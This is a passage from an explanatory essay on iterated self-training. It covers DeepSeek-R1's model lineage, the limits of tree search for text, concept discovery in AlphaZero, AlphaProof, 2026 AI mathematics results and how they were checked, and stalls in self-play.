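ρ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Once a correct attempt is more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was, the clip removes any incentive to make it even more likely during that update. D, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

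### DeepSeek-R1: one lineage, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for five related models, so we can trace what each inherited. All five come from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. Simple rules determined the reward by checking whether the final answer was correct, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

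Each R1-Zero training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in all. The model wrote attempts in batches large enough for 16 steps, so over 10,400 steps it produced about 650 batches, each from newer weights than the last. ReST-EM ran for only two or three rounds, so R1-Zero's loop was far tighter and closer to AlphaZero's continuous updates. R1-Zero also kept its weights from step to step, whereas STaR and ReST-EM started each round again from the original model.

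R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to help make a more readable model. It collected R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, another language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on this material, applied GRPO, and had the resulting model, Dev2, write solutions to a large set of problems. About 600,000 solutions passed the checks. DeepSeek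 added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the original V3-Base on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base, then GRPO | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base trained on cleaned-up solutions from R1-Zero | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
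| Dev2 | Dev1, then GRPO | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base trained on Dev2's checked solutions and other examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then GRPO with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers one model's answers to another's.

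Dev3 is the clearest case of inheritance through data. It had none of Dev2's weights and no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it did at least as well as Dev2 on all four tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Dev3's lead of about 4 points there is little more than one problem, and it is safer to say that Dev3 matched Dev2. That still passes the test for accumulated knowledge, because Dev3 could solve in one attempt what earlier models had learned to solve through thousands of steps of trial and error.

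Passing on the gains also took much less compute than finding them. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero, but only 5,000 to create the training data for the later models. A developer can use the same data to train any number of models.

R1 did not keep all of R1-Zero's ability. It scored 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8 percent, compared with 88.1 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the first drop in reasoning scores, at Dev1, to the small size of the cleaned-up dataset. Later training recovered the AIME score but not the GPQA Diamond or olympiad scores. A successor trained on selected outputs learns the qualities they were selected for, and DeepSeek had selected for readability as well as correctness.

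R1 was not purely self-taught either. Besides the human annotators, another DeepSeek model, V3, polished solutions and judged some answers against a reference when simple rules could not check them. V3-Base was also trained on web pages that, DeepSeek acknowledges, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Old test questions may have appeared on those web pages too. DeepSeek filtered its data for overlaps but concedes that it could have missed paraphrases. But R1 also solved 75 percent of AIME 2025, which came out after it was trained, so memorized answers probably explain little of its AIME 2024 score.

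The same 800,000 examples also improved models outside the lineage. When DeepSeek used them to train Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from another developer, the model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent. Singh and colleagues had found a similar but weaker effect, in which a small PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's solutions than from its own. A weaker model may learn more from a stronger model's good data than from its own trial and error.

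Slow verification was another limit. Checking a change to a large program takes much longer than comparing two numbers, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved only modestly in that area.

### Changes to the recipe by 2026

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, both from 2026, still use the core of this method. They score attempts with a verifier and compute advantages from the group's scores, as DeepSeek did.

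One difference is the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The RLHF textbook treats it as standard in GRPO, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves it out. DeepSeek had already weakened it by setting its weight, β, to 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. The penalty is also less necessary when a rule checks the answers, since the model can't raise its reward just by sounding convincing.

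Another difference is the use of tools. R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, though DeepSeek expected to fix this in its next version. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* trains models to call tools while they work on maths problems. Research papers like this one are weaker evidence of how large developers train their main models than a laboratory's own training report.

### Why tree search transfers poorly to text

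Singh and colleagues named search and planning as a promising way to strengthen their expert. Results in board games also suggest that search would help. In Hex, expert iteration beat REINFORCE, the algorithm GRPO is derived from. Yet R1 learned without tree search, and adding it is hard for several reasons.

One difficulty for tree search is the number of possible moves. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, and a game lasts perhaps 200 moves. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and R1-Zero's solutions could run to 32,768 tokens and later to twice that. A search could treat whole sentences as moves, but there is no complete list of sentences to try, and many would mean the same thing. For example, "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" and "Factorising 360 gives 8 × 9 × 5" are the same step in the divisor problem, but a simple tree would put them on separate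 branches and split its visits between them.

A more serious difficulty is judging an unfinished solution. A search needs value estimates, and DeepSeek argues that these are hard to learn for long reasoning because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. Unlike a stone in Go, which stays in place unless captured, a wrong step in a solution may do no harm if the model later corrects it.

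An experiment with PPO fits this argument. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO and with GRPO. PPO has a setting λ that, like the one in TD-Gammon, controls how strongly the final result affects earlier steps. At 0.95, a common default, the result counts for less than 1 percent 100 tokens earlier, so training on the early part of a solution depends almost entirely on the value model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this setting, but nearly as well with λ at 1, which counts the result in full at every step. The model apparently learned better when training relied less on estimates for unfinished text, although this was one model on one set of problems.

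Without reliable estimates along the way, training must determine which parts of a long solution contributed to its result. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* is an interview with a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools. In the introduction, host Dwarkesh Patel contrasts simple reinforcement learning, which must identify which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer, with AlphaGo's search, which suggests a better action at every move.

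Marking a rollout's answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, however long the solution is. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits per attempt.

Misleading value estimates can lead a search to a worse move, so Patel overstates the case by calling the search's suggestion "strictly better". This matters for language models because value estimates are their weak point. A tree search that relied on poor estimates would correct the model in detail at every step, but many of the corrections would be wrong. GRPO's single verdict is less detailed, but it comes from a reliable check.

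Language models may also have a partial substitute for a separate search algorithm. When R1 writes "wait", goes back and tries another approach, it is exploring alternatives within a single attempt. DeepSeek points out that later parts of such a solution can build on earlier ones, which independent samples can't do. Taking the most common answer from 64 samples raised the AIME 2024 score of GPT-4o, a model without this kind of long reasoning, only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. R1 reached 79.8 percent with one attempt per problem. It also uses more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 100 for 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest contest problems. Because R1 explores alternatives in the text it generates, reinforcement learning can improve how it searches as well as its answers.

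Outside search can still help. R1 solved 90 percent of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, so a verifier that always picked a right answer when there was one would score about 10 points higher than R1 does with a single attempt. DeepSeek suggests that tree search could complement long reasoning.

Tree search has had more success with proofs in a formal language, where a proof checker rejects an invalid step immediately and confirms when a proof is complete. DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for such proofs using a method modelled on AlphaZero's search.

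## Where have these loops found things no human knew?

A program can outplay every human without having found anything new, because it may just calculate further with ideas people already have. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a program plays better than humans, that it has found something they didn't know, and that they can learn what it found.

Match results can settle whether a program plays better than people. No human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. To show that a program has found something new, researchers have to identify an idea in its play or its network and check that people had not already had it. To show that people can learn the idea, they have to teach it to them and test them on fresh examples.

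The most famous candidate for a new idea is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. That makes the move very unusual, but we can't tell from a single move what idea is behind it or where else that idea would work.

### What AlphaZero rediscovered in chess

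AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games, so it found any human ideas in its network by itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such ideas in copies of the network saved during 1 million training steps.

The chess engine Stockfish contains formulas that score a position for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers calculated these scores for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict each score from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. If a probe succeeds on new positions, the network holds that information in an easily readable form. The network may still not use it, so the researchers also tried to predict its value estimate v from the human scores:

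v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is one of the human scores, b is a constant, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. A weight w far from zero means its score helps predict the network's rating of a position.

The network first gave weight to material (the total value of the pieces) and space, after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to count only after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the network's values for knights, rooks and the other pieces were close to those in chess books.

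For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, it quickly settled on many of the standard ones, around the time it learned the concepts of material and mobility.

One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material and lost all 100 of its games against the version from step 32,000. Kramnik found that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged king safety and predicted which attacks would succeed. This matches the order the formulas gave.

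AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed as it trained, though, while human players' choices broadened over the centuries. White has 20 legal first moves, and an even spread over them has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Training reduced this to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits for top players. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records pool the games of many fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

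Separately trained copies of AlphaZero also differed from each other. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main third moves, which many experts today consider equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and recorded the probability that each final network gave to these moves:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
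| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The rules and training method were the same each time, yet two runs ended with a strong preference for one move and two for the other. A lineage's strong preference is therefore poor evidence that the alternative is worse. The preference may come from the random starting weights and early games, reinforced by later training. A choice that looks like a discovery in one lineage may therefore be absent from the next.

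These findings are rediscoveries, but the human concepts mostly accounted for the earlier layers of the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network also matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely at first, and then less closely. These results left open the possibility that AlphaZero had learned concepts that human players lack.

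### Searching the network for unfamiliar concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that no human knew. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v.

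To concentrate on late and difficult learning, they took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. In each position they ran the tree search and compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered worse. They then looked for the simplest vector that told these lines apart:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

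z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small sets most entries to zero.

Suppose a layer had only three units, with activity (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) on the preferred line and (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) on the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would give 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the concept would involve only the first unit. A real layer can have 16,384 units, and each search provides many comparisons. As written, the formula also allows a vector of zeros, which satisfies every condition but identifies no concept, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

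The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through the network and counted the independent directions in its activity. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The counts for the raw positions were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so the gap in the late layer was not due to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games.

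This procedure produces many vectors that mean little or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by whether another network could learn from them. For each concept, they collected example positions and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

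The surviving concepts were quick to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student did as well on new examples as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. This passes the test for accumulated knowledge.

Another filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from k of the main directions in the human games, and then from k of the main directions in AlphaZero's games:

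novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

This test for novelty is objective but indirect. It measures whether a pattern is common in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may know an idea that they rarely get to use. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may combine familiar ones and that describing it in words will make it sound familiar.

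In one example, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, where Black could drive it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. But the pushed pawn left Black's king weaker, so a few moves later White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would have left White lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but it was unfamiliar to use a small provocation to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerged only slowly.

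### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The players first solved puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They got no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

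| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure is probably a misprint for 7 of 16, which would match the 6-point gain printed beside it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives 44 percent, which also fits 7 of 16. With either figure, the four players together went from 25 percent correct to about 46 or 47 percent.

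Every player improved, but the numbers are very small, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If they calculated it in the usual way, whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses should give a standard error of at least 0.3 across 13 concepts. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but much less decisive.

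The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters, although it compared the student networks with students trained on random positions. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from something more general than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply expect a strange quiet move and look for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. Part of the gain could also have come from one set of puzzles being easier than the other, because the researchers divided them at random and each player saw so few.

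The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. The results are reasonable evidence that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone. The researchers did not test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

Go provides far more evidence about what people learned, but less about the ideas themselves. After losing three games to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong" about Go, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

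Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to score each move by how close its estimated chance of winning came to that of the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also more often played moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

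When a program grades people who study with such programs, it is hard to tell from the score whether a player has learned an idea or copied a move. A player who memorizes the opening the program rates highest gets a higher score, even without understanding why it works. The score should still be meaningful, because these programs are so much stronger than any human, despite their blind spots. A new move might come from a player's own exploration or from the program on the player's laptop. Shin and colleagues are suitably careful and write only that the programs "may have prompted" players to break with tradition.

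The programs probably caused the improvement, given its timing. *Computers and chess masters* reviews work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

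Shin and others also used a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new program, and their play did not improve significantly, while the play of their peers with access did. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers may also have had less time to practise. Still, it is better evidence than the general trend, since a change in how all professionals played would probably have reached the soldiers too.

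Human play has also moved closer to the programs' choices. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares human moves from 300 years of matches with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose gradually, then much faster from 2017. The slow early rise suggests that people were already moving in this direction, and the programs then seem to have greatly sped up the change.

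### AlphaProof

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a discovery. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has one. Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts with a goal, such as "n² + n is even for every whole number n", and enters commands called tactics. One tactic might split the goal into two, one for even n and one for odd n. Lean either rejects each tactic or returns the goals that remain, and the proof is complete when none are left.

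DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, treats theorem proving as a game. A network suggests tactics for the current goal and estimates how many more steps the proof will need, and both guide an AlphaZero-style search. DeepMind changed the search to handle tactics that leave more than one goal. In chess, a single good move is enough, but here the program has to prove every goal, so the search scores such a branch by its hardest remaining goal.

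To train this way, AlphaProof needed problems, and people have written comparatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements. Many of these translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each one, and Lean checks the result against the statement as written. A wrong translation can waste effort or produce a trivial exercise, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

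When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof could run the same loop on that problem alone, in effect creating a short lineage of models that specialized in it. A language model generated huge numbers of variants, such as simpler versions, special cases and related statements, and AlphaProof trained on these alongside the original. If a problem asked for every function with some property, for example, a variant might ask about only the linear ones. Each variant it solved added to its training data and could help it solve the original.

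DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 points out of 42 was at the silver-medal level.

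Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days. Its main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. DeepMind's researchers list this heavy computation as a limitation, along with the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof failed to solve.

The Olympiad's problem-setters already had solutions to all six problems, so the result shows that the loop can produce difficult proofs without a proof to copy, but not that it can find mathematics nobody knew.

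### Open problems in 2026

Open research problems are a more direct test, as long as they really are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

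Later claims were more substantial. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, but conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell without expert review whether they were correct. In May it released a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that mathematicians could check. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which each result solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one.

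When a company publishes only its successes, outsiders can't tell how often its models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a test designed to measure this. Bloom selected 68 significant and difficult statements from the Erdős problems that were still open in August. Each AI model had one attempt at each statement, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program checked that the submission proved the exact statement required. An incorrect proof is therefore unlikely to be accepted, although someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

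OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then ran further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt, and problem 126 in all four, but it solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. The computation for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

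These failure rates probably overstate the difficulty of the mathematics, because the models also had to write everything in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language. A later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Progress since then has been very fast. By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers on October 6. Epoch's count includes any human solutions and doesn't show how many attempts OpenAI made. But Bloom had fixed the list before the release, so OpenAI could not pick the problems to suit its results. Solving a quarter of the list in about two months is therefore better evidence of progress than solving a larger number of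 problems OpenAI chose itself.

### How much of this has anyone checked?

The evidence is strongest for Epoch AI's five solutions, because Epoch itself ran both the model and the checker. The evidence for the best-known results is more mixed.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It also released a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution,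 and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's argument.

It is also unclear how independent the discovery was. OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Even that rumour would have helped, since it suggested that one of the problems was within reach. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic researcher, suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution, so the proof may have been new but not far beyond what people could have found.

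The October release is too large for anyone to have checked in full. It contains 722 papers on 372 problems, and the authors have already withdrawn or corrected some because of errors that affected the results, according to *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a Russian-language 24tv.ua report that draws on an article in The Conversation. The papers include claimed advances related to three other Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean proof can settle whether a particular statement holds, but experts need to read the papers that lack one.

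On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Experts can now examine both. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Outside experts can't check this claim yet, because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

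Correct proofs have so far taught people less than Go programs did. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR about the Navier–Stokes proof, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof. The unit-distance disproof may have taught people more, since OpenAI writes that it has already inspired further work, though this is the company's own assessment. Mathematicians have to find an idea in a long proof before they can use it, whereas a Go professional can try a program's move in the next game and see what happens.

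### What the mathematical results show about the loop

Researchers have described how each generation of AlphaZero produced the training data for the next, and they have largely done the same for AlphaProof. OpenAI has not given a comparable account of the models behind its 2026 results. Epoch AI points out that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they obtained them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper on the test, likewise argues that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study.

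A new proof could have several explanations. The model may have learned useful methods from earlier models' successful attempts, as expert iteration would predict. It may have learned them from human papers. Or it may have spent so much computation on so many attempts that one succeeded. All three could contribute to the same proof, but only the first would be evidence that a lineage of models is accumulating mathematical knowledge.

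Astra's record on the Erdős problems provides slightly more evidence. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck played little part, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on both. But Sol had only one attempt at each, and if it had an even chance of solving each problem, it would fail on both a quarter of the time. Even if the difference between the models is real, these results don't explain where Astra's extra ability came from.

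A developer could test this by training a successor on a model's verified proofs, withholding some of the problems, and comparing it with a successor trained the same way but without those proofs. If the first solved more of the withheld problems with the same amount of computation, the lineage would have passed on something more general than a set of answers. Outsiders will find this increasingly hard to test because later models can be trained on the published proofs. Epoch AI plans to drop problems that were solved before a model's training data ends, so that models don't get credit for remembering proofs. But dropping those problems can't show how much a model learned from its predecessors' attempts and how much it learned from mathematicians' explanations of them.

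## Where does self-play in games stall or leave gaps?

Outsiders can't retrace how OpenAI's models learned to solve open problems in mathematics, but anyone with a graphics card can train a series of models on a small board game and watch where it stops improving. Progress can stop because the program already plays perfectly, its network is too small to learn more, it keeps cycling through the same strategies, or its games never reach the positions it plays badly. The remedy depends on the cause, since a larger network won't help a program that already plays perfectly, nor will more self-play help one whose own games never expose its mistakes.

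### Perfect play and undersized networks

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. According to Jones, the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. This gives the rating scale a fixed top, which Jones set at 0 Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings. Anthony and colleagues beat MoHex 1.0 on a 9 × 9 board, so whether MoHex plays perfectly presumably depends on its version and thinking time.

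Each run followed a rough S-shaped curve, starting with random play, climbing, and then levelling off. The best runs levelled off at 0, on a par with MoHex, while smaller networks levelled off below it. On the climb, the best rating for a given amount of training was roughly

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · n − 4,400

On a 9 × 9 board, training with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations gives a rating of about −620, and perfect play takes about 16 times as many operations. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

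When a run levels off at 0, the network has nothing left to learn about winning. If a small network levels off at −400, further training is mostly wasted, but a larger network could score higher. Developers can plan for this, at least in simple games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago and uses them to derive the best network size for a given amount of computation.

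More search during play can also make up for limited training. Jones found that, at a given strength, ten times as much training computation replaced about 15 times as much search. But strength that comes from extra search does not count as accumulated knowledge.

Elo ratings miss some kinds of stall because they are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. Jones notes that they are uninformative in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

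### Going round in circles

Suppose the first model in a lineage always plays rock. A successor trained to beat it always plays paper, the next always plays scissors, and the one after that always plays rock again. Each generation wins every game against its predecessor, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent test, even though the fourth model plays exactly as the first did.

One remedy is to train each successor against all the earlier generations, which is called fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper. Against a history of one rock and one paper, paper is still best, since it wins once and draws once, while scissors wins once and loses once. Scissors does equally well only after a second paper joins the history. As the history grows, the generations switch moves less and less often, and each move's share of the history approaches one third. No opponent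 can exploit a player who picks each move at random with probability one third.

This works because rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A(x, y) be the first player's average score when the players use strategies x and y, which may be random mixtures of moves. In any finite game of this kind,

maxₓ min_y A(x, y) = min_y maxₓ A(x, y) = v

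The left side is the best average score the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. The middle is the lowest average score the second player can hold the first player to. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. A pair of strategies that achieves both guarantees is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

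Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In one such version, fictitious play, each new strategy must be an exact best reply to the average of all earlier ones. Convergence is guaranteed only for that average, not for the latest strategy, and only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. AlphaZero meets none of these conditions, since it plays its latest network against itself for a limited time and learns only an approximate reply.

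### Why plain self-play works as well as it does

Plain self-play still produced superhuman Go programs, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and the width at each height shows how many strategies beat each other in circles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. At middling strength there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near the top, the circles largely disappear because strong players leave few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

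Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. In Go, each player could open by placing stones in one half of the board, in an order that encodes a message of about 1,000 bits. Each strategy could identify itself with this message, read its opponent's message, and look up in a table whether to win or lose. Any table is possible, including one in which 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies form a single circle. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

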